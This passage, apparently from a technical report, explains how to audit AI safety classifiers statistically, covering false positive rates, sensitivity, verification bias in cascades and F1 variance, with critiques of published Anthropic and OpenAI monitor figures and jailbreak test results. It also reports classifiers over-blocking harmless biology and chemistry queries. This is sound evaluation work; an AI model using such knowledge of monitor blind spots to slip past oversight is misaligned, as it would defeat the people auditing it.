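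Cunningham and colleagues describe 0.05% as substantially lower than the first system's 0.38%, but the 0.05% is the share of queries that the classifiers flagged, while the 0.38% is a rise in refusals over an unguarded model, in percentage points. The rules also differed. The 0.38-point figure came from classifiers for chemical weapons only. When Sharma and colleagues used a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refusals reached about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

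The later paper's summary of its own systems gives a fairer comparison. A last-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic and the final cascade refused 0.050%, a reduction of about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. For a 95% interval for the difference between those two rates to exclude zero, each design would need a separate sample of about 7 million queries.

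The same figures show that a refusal rate set on one source of conversations carries over poorly to another. The developers set the thresholds of both the last-generation system and the single exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

The flag rate also depends on whether it is counted per query or per conversation. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 0.5% of ten-query conversations would contain at least one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports its figure of under 5% by session, so an auditor can't compare it directly with a rate per query.

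System cards from 2026 also report refusals of harmless requests, but many of these figures describe the model without its classifiers. Anthropic's September card reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% (± 0.06%) of harmless requests about sensitive topics with the Claude.ai system prompt, and 0% through the developer interface with no system prompt. Anthropic ran both tests without the production safeguards. Readers also need the sample size to interpret the 0%, because no refusals among 300 prompts would put the rate below 1%, while none among 30,000 would put it below 0.01%.

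The card compares how often different models' classifiers blocked defensive coding in sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked it significantly less often than Fable 5's but more often than Opus 5's. On searches for vulnerabilities in source code, Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Opus 5 had at launch, a gap that Anthropic calls "likely within noise". An auditor could check that judgement by running both classifiers on the same sessions and counting how often they disagree, as in the paired calculation above.

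OpenAI's public descriptions raise the same difficulty. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models and can create friction for harmless users. A tenfold rise in blocks could come with almost any change in the false positive rate. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but this concerns the model's own responses, not how often a classifier interrupts it.

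### Subject areas

An overall false positive rate is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. If a classifier had an overall rate of 0.05% and all its false positives fell on a subject that made up 1% of traffic, the rate for that subject would be 5%.

Sharma and colleagues found this kind of concentration in 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, half single-turn and half multi-turn. The model refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the rise of 0.38 percentage points on general traffic. With about 34 blocked conversations, the Wilson interval is 2.4% to 4.7%, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

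The rate of wrongly blocked questions depended on difficulty as well as subject. The same classifiers blocked 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Chemists could therefore have been blocked much more often than the average user, and researchers more often than students. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same robustness to jailbreaks.

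Fable 5 was an extreme case of blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, deliberately including many harmless ones. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the model-testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both findings are compatible with safeguards that triggered in under 5% of sessions overall.

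The August update cut biology-related fallbacks, where a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. If nearly every biology query had triggered a fallback before, about 15% still would. Some of those would be requests with both harmful and beneficial uses, which Anthropic intends to block. Testing 500 biology queries would estimate a 15% rate to within about 3 percentage points.

Small samples can show that an area has a serious problem, but not that it is fine. An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 15 MMLU questions from each of eight subjects to Fable 5. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, 11 virology questions, and no mathematics questions. The exact interval for biology is 78% to 100%, which is strong evidence of heavy blocking on those questions. The interval for mathematics is 0% to 22%, so the true block rate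 there could still be as high as about one in five.

The test's author also concludes that the classifier blocks high-school biology more than virology. The evidence for this is weak because, if the two rates were equal, a gap at least as large as 15 blocks against 11 would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample. None of the 15 computer security questions triggered a block, in contrast to the Vals AI result. "Cybersecurity" is probably too broad to be a single area, because a question about security concepts looks very different from a request to find a vulnerability. Coding is also worth testing separately, since Anthropic warned in June that a new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

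The formula for relative precision gives the sample for each area.

| Expected false positive rate | Example | Harmless cases needed for ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Running example, all traffic | 192,000 |
| 1.5% | MMLU chemistry questions | 6,300 |
| 3.4% | WildChat chemistry conversations | 2,700 |
| 26% | GPQA chemistry questions | 270 |

The areas with the worst problems need the fewest cases, provided the auditor can find those cases. If chemistry makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample would need about 270,000 conversations to include 2,700 about chemistry. Sorting traffic by topic first and then sampling within each topic takes much less work. Sharma and colleagues did this, using a language model to pick out the chemistry conversations.

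Sampling by topic can also make the overall estimate cheaper. The auditor multiplies each area's false positive rate *pₖ* by its share of harmless traffic *wₖ* and adds up the results. The standard error is

SE = √( Σ *wₖ*² *pₖ* (1 − *pₖ*) / *nₖ* )

where *nₖ* is the number of conversations tested in area *k*. Suppose chemistry has a rate of 3.4% and a share of 1%, and the other 99% of traffic has a rate of 0.016%, which makes 0.05% overall. Testing 2,700 chemistry conversations and 100,000 others would estimate the overall rate to within about 21% of its value. A simple random sample needs almost twice as many conversations for similar precision.

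If an auditor calculates separate 95% intervals for ten areas, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them misses the true rate. Using 99.5% intervals lowers that chance to about 5%, but roughly doubles the sample each area needs for the same precision.

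## Sensitivity: how many harmful cases to test and where to find them

The formula that Whittle and colleagues give for sensitivity looks like the one for specificity, with the prevalence φ in place of 1 − φ:

*N* = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / ( SE² × φ )

The factor 1 − φ hardly changed the sample size, but dividing by a φ of 1 in 10,000 multiplies it by 10,000. Without φ, the formula gives only the number of harmful cases. For the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.95, the total sample and the number of harmful cases are as follows.

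| Width of the 95% interval | Harmful cases | Misses expected among them | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73 | 4 | 730,000 |
| 0.04 | 457 | 23 | 4.6 million |
| 0.02 | 1,825 | 91 | 18 million |

The suggested interval width of 0.1 is too large to be much use. If the classifier caught 69 of 73 harmful cases, the Wilson interval for the miss rate would run from 2.2% to 13.3%, so the classifier might be missing anywhere from one harmful request in 45 to one in 8. If it caught 434 of 457, the interval would run from 3.4% to 7.4%.

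But finding 457 harmful cases would take about 4.6 million randomly sampled conversations. At a minute each, one person would need about 38 years of full-time work to label them. If harmful conversations were ten times rarer, it would take 46 million conversations. A less sensitive classifier also requires more harmful cases for the same interval width. At a sensitivity of 0.80, an interval 0.04 wide requires 1,537.

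### Collecting harmful cases separately

The usual solution is to collect harmful cases from any available source. The auditor then needs 457 of them regardless of prevalence, and can measure specificity on a separate sample of ordinary traffic. For example, the test set in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, like the one for GPT-5.6, includes conversations from its investigators alongside the borderline and synthetic cases.

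A collected set gives no information about prevalence. Suppose the auditor combines 457 harmful cases with 10,000 harmless ones. The running example's classifier would flag about 434 of the harmful cases and 5 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be right, compared with 16% in real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a PPV of 64.7% for a biology monitor on a set of deliberately hard prompts. A different mix of harmful and harmless prompts would have given a different PPV, so this figure can't be applied to real traffic.

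Sensitivity survives the change of mix if the collected cases resemble the harmful cases in traffic, which is a large assumption.

### Sampling by score

Another option, which statisticians call two-phase sampling, keeps the link to real traffic. The classifier scores every conversation, which takes little compute, and the auditor sorts the conversations into bands by score. Because labels are expensive, the auditor labels a large share of the high-scoring bands and a small share of the low-scoring ones, then corrects for the difference in labeling rates.

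Suppose band *h* contains *Nₕ* conversations, and the auditor labels a random *nₕ* of them and finds *mₕ* harmful. Each labelled conversation stands for *Nₕ* / *nₕ* conversations, so the estimated number of harmful ones in the band is

*Hₕ* = *mₕ* × *Nₕ* / *nₕ*

and the estimated sensitivity is

*S* = (sum of *Hₕ* over the flagged bands) / (sum of *Hₕ* over all bands)

If the auditor labels every flagged conversation, all the sampling error comes from the bands that passed. Writing *H* for the estimated total of harmful conversations and *pₕ* for *mₕ* / *nₕ*,

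SE ≈ ( *S* / *H* ) × √( Σ *Nₕ*² × *pₕ* (1 − *pₕ*) / *nₕ* × (1 − *nₕ* / *Nₕ*) )

where the sum covers only the passed bands. Each harmful case found adds roughly the square of its weight to that sum, which is where the trouble starts.

In the running example, ten million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 950 of them. Suppose that of the 50 it misses, 20 score just under the threshold and 30 score low.

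| Band | Conversations | Truly harmful | Labelled | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,950 | 950 | 5,950 | 950 | 1 | 950 |
| Just under the threshold | 50,000 | 20 | 25,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Low scores | 9,944,050 | 30 | 500,000 | 2 | 19.9 | 40 |

The estimated sensitivity is 950 / 1,010, or 0.941, with a standard error of 0.026. The auditor has found 962 harmful conversations, but the two from the low band account for about 97% of the variance. If the low band had yielded one harmful conversation, the estimate would have been 0.960. With three, it would have been 0.923.

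About one in five such audits would find no harmful cases in the low band. The sensitivity estimate would then be 0.979, and the formula would give an interval of 0.971 to 0.988, which excludes the true value of 0.95. The rule of three works better here. By that rule, finding no harmful cases among 500,000 is still compatible with about 60 in the whole band, which would make the sensitivity 0.92. Even when an audit finds two, an exact interval for the count is safer than the standard error, and it gives a sensitivity of roughly 0.85 to 0.97.

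The auditor also saved only about 27% of the labels, using about 531,000 to get an interval about 0.1 wide when a plain random sample would have needed 730,000. Dividing the labels differently between the bands would hardly help, because the split is already close to the standard rule of sampling each band in proportion to *Nₕ* √*pₕ*. Here that rule means labelling about 17 low-scoring conversations for each one just under the threshold, and the auditor labelled 20.

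If all 50 misses had scored just under the threshold, 31,000 labels would have given an interval about 0.03 wide. Sampling by score works very well when a classifier's misses fall just under the threshold, but the auditor can't know that they do without searching the low scores, which takes many labels.

A second detector can help, because a classifier's own scores are a poor guide to the harm it doesn't recognize. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, a linear probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. An auditor could therefore re-sort the low-scoring traffic with a different kind of detector. If that detector moved 25 of the 30 low-scoring misses into a new band of 50,000 conversations, labelling half of that band would roughly halve the expected width of the interval.

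The auditor could skip the low scores altogether by taking the harmful cases that the second detector found and calculating the share that the classifier also flagged. This gives the right sensitivity only if the two detectors make their errors independently.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest how inaccurate it can be to assume that two checks make independent errors. Its monitor checks both the user's prompt and the model's reply. On the biology test set, the prompt check caught 87.7% of cases, the reply check 89.7%, and the whole system 94.8%. For cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If both checks ran on the same cases and a flag from either one counts as a catch, independent errors would have left 1.3% of biology cases and 5.1% of cybersecurity cases uncaught. The system actually missed 5.2% and 19.4%.

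An auditor who tested the cybersecurity prompt check only on cases that the reply check caught would estimate its sensitivity at 93%, when the real figure is 75%. Two checks from the same developer on the same conversation are probably more alike than two unrelated detectors, so this overestimate may be close to the worst case. But the estimate will be too high whenever the detectors tend to miss the same cases.

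### Reviewing only flagged traffic

In medicine, verification bias occurs when only some patients get the definitive test. If doctors biopsy only patients whose scan looked suspicious, nobody counts the cancers that the scan missed, and the scan appears more sensitive than it is.

A developer's review staff face the same problem because they see only flagged conversations. In the running example, they would review 595 flagged conversations and find 95 harmful ones. They would know of no misses, so they would calculate a sensitivity of 100%. They would get the same result if the classifier had caught only 50 of the 100 harmful conversations. Reviewing flags can measure PPV but not sensitivity.

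Reviewing a few passed conversations doesn't remove the bias unless the auditor also applies the weights. In the two-phase example, reviewers found 950 harmful conversations among those flagged and 12 among the passed conversations they checked. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 0.988, while the weighted estimate was 0.941.

The bias can also get into a collected test set. OpenAI says that accounts that reach set risk thresholds in its monitoring systems may get deeper review. An investigator who opens such an account may find harmful conversations that the monitor missed, and these are worth including. But the investigator would never see a user who had never set off the monitor, so a test set built this way would lean towards users the monitor already flags. The card doesn't say how the investigators found the cases they contributed.

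In a cascade, the bias can hide all the harmful cases that the first stage misses. Cunningham and colleagues' probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the second stage never scored the rest.

Harmful cases are easier to find in escalated traffic than in all traffic, but those cases can be used to measure only the second stage's sensitivity. If a million exchanges included 100 harmful ones and the probe escalated 98 of them, about 1 in 560 escalated exchanges would be harmful. At that rate, an auditor could find 457 harmful cases by labelling 256,000 escalated exchanges. Suppose the second stage flags 97% of the harmful exchanges it receives. The auditor would measure 97% whether the probe escalated 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges or only 80, but if it escalated 80, the whole cascade would catch only 78%.

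To check the probe by random sampling, the auditor has to search the other 94.5% of traffic. The auditor would have to label about 1.4 million exchanges, and find none harmful, to show with 95% confidence that the probe misses no more than 2% of harmful exchanges. Even a limit of 10% would require about 284,000.

OpenAI's system has the same weakness in a different place, because its first tier selects conversations by topic. The GPT-5 card reports that the topic classifier recognized 96.0% of biology conversations and that the second-tier monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones in its own test. If both rates applied to the same harmful conversations, the system would catch about 80% of them. The true rate could be lower, because the two figures came from different test sets and a disguised harmful request may look less like biology than an ordinary question does. OpenAI's later card for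 GPT-5.6 avoids this problem by reporting end-to-end figures.

The easiest way to estimate end-to-end sensitivity is to run a collected set of harmful cases through the whole cascade. This avoids verification bias as long as nobody used the classifier, or a closely related one, to choose the cases.

### Which harmful cases are in the set

A scan finds large tumours more easily than small ones, so its sensitivity is higher among hospital patients, many of whom have advanced disease, than among apparently healthy people who come for screening. Clinicians call this a spectrum effect. Whittle and colleagues warn that threshold measures such as sensitivity can change when the population changes and are likely to vary between subgroups.

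Harmful requests vary at least as much as tumours. If a share *πₖ* of harmful cases are of kind *k*, and the classifier catches a proportion *sₖ* of that kind, then

sensitivity = Σ *πₖ* *sₖ*

The proportions *sₖ* are properties of the classifier, whereas whoever assembled the test set determined the shares *πₖ*. The next table shows results for one hypothetical classifier on three mixes of cases.

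| Kind of harmful case | Share caught | Synthetic set | Past attacks | Real misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.99 | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| Known jailbreaks | 0.95 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Requests built up over many turns | 0.70 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | | **0.986** | **0.954** | **0.899** |

The miss rate is 1.4% on the synthetic set and 10.1% in real misuse. A bigger synthetic set would only narrow the interval around 1.4%.

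The remedy is to report sensitivity separately for each kind of harmful case, so that others can apply their own estimate of the mix. Each kind then needs its own sample: 73 known jailbreaks and 323 multi-turn requests for a confidence interval 0.1 wide. The hardest part is identifying the kinds, because any that are overlooked get a share of zero in the mix.

OpenAI's tests of its models' own behavior on cybersecurity requests show that the source of test cases can affect the results. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that the model followed the company's cybersecurity policy on 92.8% of test cases from real traffic and 97.5% of synthetic ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 98.1% and 99.8%. All six models in the two cards did worse on real traffic. The source also affected how the models ranked, as GPT-5.5 had the best synthetic score of the three models in its card but the worst score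 on real traffic.

These scores aren't sensitivities, because they cover harmless requests as well as harmful ones and don't involve the monitors. OpenAI chose the GPT-5.5 prompts to be hard, partly by taking cases that a classifier had flagged, and says they don't represent ordinary traffic. Testing a monitor on such prompts could overestimate its sensitivity, because an earlier classifier had flagged some of them.

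Past attacks have their own bias, because they may have been chosen for beating an earlier system. Part of the GPT-5 monitor's test set consisted of successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The earlier version's sensitivity on those cases would therefore be about zero, and almost any new version would look like an improvement. The Astra card contains an extreme example, again from a test of models without their classifiers. Attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of those on high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's figure more informative, though people who attack the new model will also adapt to it.

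Outside organizations often draw the line between harmful and harmless differently from the developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra on its own requests. According to the Astra card, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2%, although OpenAI's own test had put the GPT-5.6 biology monitor at 94.8%.

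The two GPT-5.6 figures measure different things. SecureBio counted refusals by the model as well as blocks, and it noted that the other answers varied a lot in risk. OpenAI's policy may allow some of them. Still, the 29-percentage-point gap is far larger than sampling error could explain in a test of even a few hundred requests.

Cases of real misuse would be the best test, but they are rare, and a developer knows only about the ones somebody caught. A sensible test set therefore mixes sources, as OpenAI's does, but OpenAI's published figures aren't broken down by source. If the monitor caught 99% of the synthetic cases and 85% of the investigators' cases, an average would hide the 85%, which is the more important number.

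### Developers' published figures

Most published sensitivities come without a test-set size. Where the size is missing, the intervals below use 500 cases for illustration. All are Wilson intervals.

| System and test | Share caught or stopped | Test-set size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5: topic classifier, biology conversations | 96.0% | Not given | 93.9% to 97.4% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5: reasoning monitor, hard biology cases | 83.8% | Not given | 80.3% to 86.8% |
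| OpenAI, GPT-5: reply monitor, reviewed biology jailbreaks | 96.7% | 60 | 88.6% to 99.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6: whole monitor, biology | 94.8% | Not given | 92.5% to 96.4% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6: whole monitor, cybersecurity | 80.6% | Not given | 76.9% to 83.8% |
| Anthropic: best linear probe, weapons-related attacks | 98.6% | About 7,000 | 98.3% to 98.8% |

The biology figure rose from 83.8% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for GPT-5.6, but the monitor may have improved a great deal or hardly at all, because the two tests differed. The first test covered one tier, on a set built partly from earlier misses, while the second covered the whole system on a different set. With 500 cases in each test, the rise would be far too large to be due to chance, but it could still be due to these differences.

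The 60 jailbreaks came from a public red-teaming contest against GPT-5, in which participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten from each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and that the other two weren't harmful. If those two are excluded, the monitor caught all 58 harmful cases, with an exact interval of 93.8% to 100%. Because the cases came from only six groups of related attacks, they provide less information than 58 independent cases would.

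In a separate exercise, 19 biologists reported 46 possible jailbreaks of GPT-5. OpenAI judged that 3 of these contained practically useful information for developing a biological weapon, and says the monitor would have blocked all 3. These cases matter most, but a monitor that caught only 29% of such cases would have a 2.5% chance of catching all 3.

Anthropic's figure has the narrowest interval but needs the most careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues report that about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against their best probe, on a set of about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. An attack succeeded if the model's reply was harmful and the classifier never flagged it. An attack could therefore fail even if the classifier flagged nothing, because the model refused or gave a useless answer.

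If 1.4% is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, about 98 attacks succeeded. The probe's miss rate would then be 1.4% if every reply had been harmful, but 4.9% if only 2,000 had been. To calculate the classifier's sensitivity, an auditor needs to know how many replies were harmful before the classifier acted.

When a test-set size isn't reported, readers can estimate it by putting the published rate and the width of its interval into the planning formula. The Astra card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its classifiers, refused 59.0% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, with an interval of 53.9% to 64.1%. Putting 0.59 and a width of 0.102 into the formula gives about 360 prompts. Readers could do the same for the monitors' figures if those were published with intervals.

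## Predictive values, accuracy and the F1 score

An auditor can measure sensitivity on a collected set of harmful cases and specificity on a separate sample of ordinary traffic. Positive predictive value, negative predictive value, accuracy and the F1 score combine harmful and harmless cases, so they depend on prevalence. If the test set has a different mix from real traffic, adding more cases won't correct them.

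### Positive predictive value

The classifier rightly flags a share φ × sensitivity of all conversations and wrongly flags a share (1 − φ) × (1 − specificity). PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = φ × sensitivity / ( φ × sensitivity + (1 − φ) × (1 − specificity) )

In the running example, the PPV is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.00049995), or 0.16. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses the same formula to report PPV at an assumed real-world prevalence instead of the PPV in its own test set.

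Writing PPV as odds makes the effect of prevalence easier to see:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = φ / (1 − φ) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last fraction is 0.95 / 0.0005, so the classifier is 1,900 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one. But there are 9,999 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so there are only 0.19 true positives per false positive. Only the prevalence changes in the next table.

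| Prevalence | PPV | Harmful conversations per million passed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.999 | 47,600 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 505 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.66 | 50 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

Since nobody knows the real prevalence precisely, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting PPV over a plausible range of prevalences.

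For the sample size, Whittle and colleagues give

*N* = PPV² × (1 − PPV) / ( SE² × φ × sensitivity )

This is the usual formula for a proportion divided by the flag rate, which equals φ × sensitivity / PPV. For an interval 0.1 wide, the running example requires about 206 flagged conversations, and finding that many takes about 347,000 random ones. The classifier has to score all 347,000, but the auditor only has to label the 206, which takes about three and a half hours at a minute each. PPV therefore takes by far the least labelling of the measures to estimate on real traffic.

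An auditor who has no estimate of the PPV can assume 0.5, which gives the largest requirement, 385 flags. Anthropic's cascade flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so about 770,000 exchanges would yield that many. Labelling those flags would show how many were wrong, which can't be determined from the flag rate.

Evaluators can also calculate PPV from separate estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, but any error in the assumed prevalence carries over to the result. If the true prevalence is between half and double the assumed 1 in 10,000, the PPV could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.28, even when sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. Labelling 206 flags gives a narrower range and doesn't require an assumed prevalence.

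The same labels also give a minimum for the prevalence. Multiplying PPV by the flag rate gives the rate of harmful conversations caught, here 95 per million, and the true prevalence can't be lower than that. How much higher it is depends on how many harmful conversations the classifier missed, which can't be determined from the flagged conversations alone.

### Negative predictive value and accuracy

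The corresponding formula for NPV is

NPV = (1 − φ) × specificity / ( (1 − φ) × specificity + φ × (1 − sensitivity) )

In the running example, about 5 in a million passed conversations are harmful, so the NPV is 0.999995. A target width of 0.1 is as useless here as it was for the false positive rate. To estimate the rate of 5 in a million to within 50% of its value, the auditor would have to label about 3.1 million passed conversations, and to within 20%, about 19 million.

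An auditor would learn very little from a smaller test. Suppose the auditor labels 30,000 passed conversations and finds none harmful. By the rule of three, fewer than 1 in 10,000 passed conversations are harmful, with 95% confidence. But 1 in 10,000 is the prevalence in all traffic, so a system with no classifier would have an NPV of 0.9999, and the auditor's result is compatible with a classifier that catches nothing.

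When flags are rare, the share of passed conversations that are harmful is almost exactly the prevalence times the miss rate. An auditor can therefore measure the miss rate on collected harmful cases and multiply it by a range of prevalences to estimate how much harm gets through. If the product is 5 per million, a service with a billion conversations would let through about 5,000 harmful ones.

Van Calster and colleagues consider PPV and NPV more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity and specificity, because a doctor knows the model's classification and wants to know the outcome. Someone reviewing flagged conversations is in the same position, and PPV is the probability that the next conversation in the queue is harmful. Nobody uses NPV in this way, because nobody decides what to do about each conversation the classifier passes.

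Accuracy is φ × sensitivity + (1 − φ) × specificity. Blocking nothing has a higher accuracy (99.99%) than the running example's classifier (99.95%) because accuracy weights interrupting a chemistry student and missing a weapons request equally. Using a classifier turns some misses into true positives and some true negatives into false positives, so it raises accuracy only if more than half of its flags are correct. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to be below about 1 in 10,500.

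This can happen even when the outcome isn't rare. At a threshold of 0.1, the COVID-19 model's accuracy was 0.510, whereas predicting that no patient would deteriorate would have given an accuracy of about 0.57.

### The variance of the F1 score

The F1 score combines PPV and sensitivity, so its standard error depends on theirs. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, June 2024 preprint) presented a closed-form formula, which gives the sample size in a single calculation. Its inputs included target standard errors for PPV and sensitivity as well as for F1. For the COVID-19 model, the formula gave a sample size of 379 patients.

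All three standard errors depend on *N*, so a planner can't choose them separately. The figure of 379 comes from setting all three interval widths to 0.1, but a study of 379 patients would give an interval for this model's sensitivity about 0.03 wide. The version published in July 2025 therefore uses the iterative method mentioned earlier, which recalculates the standard errors of PPV and sensitivity at each candidate *N*. This gives 400 patients.

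The underlying formula comes from the delta method, which approximates a curved function by its slope near the expected values. Write *P* for PPV and *R* for sensitivity, so that F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If *P* changes slightly, F1 changes by 2*R*² / (*P* + *R*)² times as much. If *R* changes slightly, the multiplier is 2*P*² / (*P* + *R*)². The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is then

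Var(F1) = 4 × [ *R*⁴ Var(*P*) + *P*⁴ Var(*R*) + 2*P*²*R*² Cov(*P*, *R*) ] / (*P* + *R*)⁴

The covariance Cov(*P*, *R*) measures how far the two estimates rise and fall together from sample to sample. They do so because both contain the true positives: a sample that happens to include more of them raises both PPV and sensitivity. Applying the delta method to the counts gives

Cov(*P*, *R*) = *P* (1 − *P*)(1 − *R*) / (*N*φ)

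There is a shorter route to the same variance. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F\**, point out that a simple transformation turns F1 into an ordinary proportion:

*J* = F1 / (2 − F1) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

*J* is the share of true positives among the "relevant" cases, which are those that are harmful, flagged or both. As a proportion of ν relevant cases, it has the familiar variance *J*(1 − *J*) / ν. Converting back to F1 gives the formula in Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*:

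Var(F1) = F1 (1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2ν)

The two routes give the same variance, which is 0.099 / *N* for a balanced test set where PPV, sensitivity and specificity are all 0.9.

The second formula also makes iteration unnecessary. The number of relevant cases needed for an interval of width *W* is

ν = 15.4 × F1 (1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2*W*²)

and dividing ν by the share of relevant cases gives *N*. So there is a closed form after all, and it needs no targets for PPV or sensitivity. For the running example, an interval 0.1 wide takes 455 relevant cases, or about 758,000 random conversations.

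Lam and colleagues recommend Wilson-type intervals over simple ones for reporting a finished test. One of their methods calculates the Wilson interval for *J* and converts each end to F1 with 2*J* / (1 + *J*). Suppose 100,000 conversations produce 9 true positives, 50 false positives and 1 miss. Then *J* is 9/60, F1 is 0.26, and the interval for F1 is 0.15 to 0.41.

### An extra term in the published formula

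The delta method gives a smaller sample than the published 400 because Whittle and colleagues' covariance has a second term:

*P* (1 − *P*) × specificity / ( *N* (1 − φ) )

By the same method, this is the covariance of PPV with specificity. F1 doesn't include specificity, so the term doesn't belong in its variance.

The term probably comes from the formula that Whittle and colleagues adapted. In *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) derived variances for classifiers with several classes. One version of their macro-averaged score is the harmonic mean of the average PPV and the average sensitivity across all classes. Its covariance has two sums, one pairing each class's PPV with the same class's sensitivity and the other pairing it with the sensitivity of every other class. With only two classes, harmful and harmless,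 the "sensitivity" of the harmless class is specificity. A macro-average includes both classes, so it needs the second sum, but an F1 score for the harmful class alone does not need it.

The effect on the sample size for an interval 0.1 wide is as follows.

| Case | With the extra term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 model, threshold 0.1 | 400 | 362 |
| COVID-19 model, threshold 0.3 | 552 | 397 |
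| Balanced set, all three measures 0.9 | 277 | 153 |
| Running example | 758,000 | 758,000 |

Readers can reproduce these calculations from the rounded values in the paper if they use 0.4318 for the prevalence of deterioration. The published prevalence, rounded to 0.43, gives slightly different answers.

Another check uses a small table of 90 true positives, 10 false positives, 10 misses and 90 true negatives. The published formula gives a standard error of 0.030 for F1, and the formula based on *J* gives 0.022. Adding a million harmless conversations that the classifier rightly passes doesn't change F1 or the 110 cases it is calculated from. Its standard error should therefore stay the same, but the published formula's value falls from 0.030 to 0.022.

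The error is safe because it makes studies larger than they need to be, and in the COVID-19 example NPV required more patients anyway. It is largest for balanced test sets, which AI developers often use to test safety classifiers, and could lead an auditor planning such a test to collect 80% more cases than necessary. On real traffic it makes no practical difference. In the running example, the extra term adds about 25 conversations to the 758,000.

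### F1 scores of open guard models

Papers on open guard models, which are safety classifiers that anyone can download, usually report F1 as the main result, generally on a scale of 0 to 100. For example, *GLiGuard* (2026) reports F1 on nine benchmarks, and its developers chose the rule for combining the model's outputs that gave the highest average F1.

These scores come from test sets with a much higher proportion of harmful cases than ordinary traffic. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a set of 1,412 prompts on politically sensitive topics, of which 862 (61%) are harmful. Blocking every prompt would give a PPV of 0.61, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 score of 76 out of 100. The best of the seven rival guards in the report's table scored 48, though the set follows Qwen's own policy, which the rivals' developers didn't design for. On traffic where 1 conversation in 10,000 is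 harmful, blocking everything would give an F1 score of 0.02 on the same scale.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports both error rates, so readers can recalculate its F1 at another prevalence. Its smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9 over seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. If those rates held where 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, PPV would be about 0.002 and F1 about 0.4 out of 100. The guard would raise about 475 false alarms for every harmful prompt it caught. With the same miss rate, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 94,000 to reach an F1 of 90 on such traffic.

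This calculation probably understates F1 on real traffic. Benchmarks often include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a guard should make fewer mistakes on everyday requests. HaloGuard also covers many kinds of harm besides weapons and hacking, and requests involving those other harms may be more common than 1 in 10,000. Even so, if the false positive rate on real traffic were a hundredth of the benchmark rate, F1 would be only about 29.

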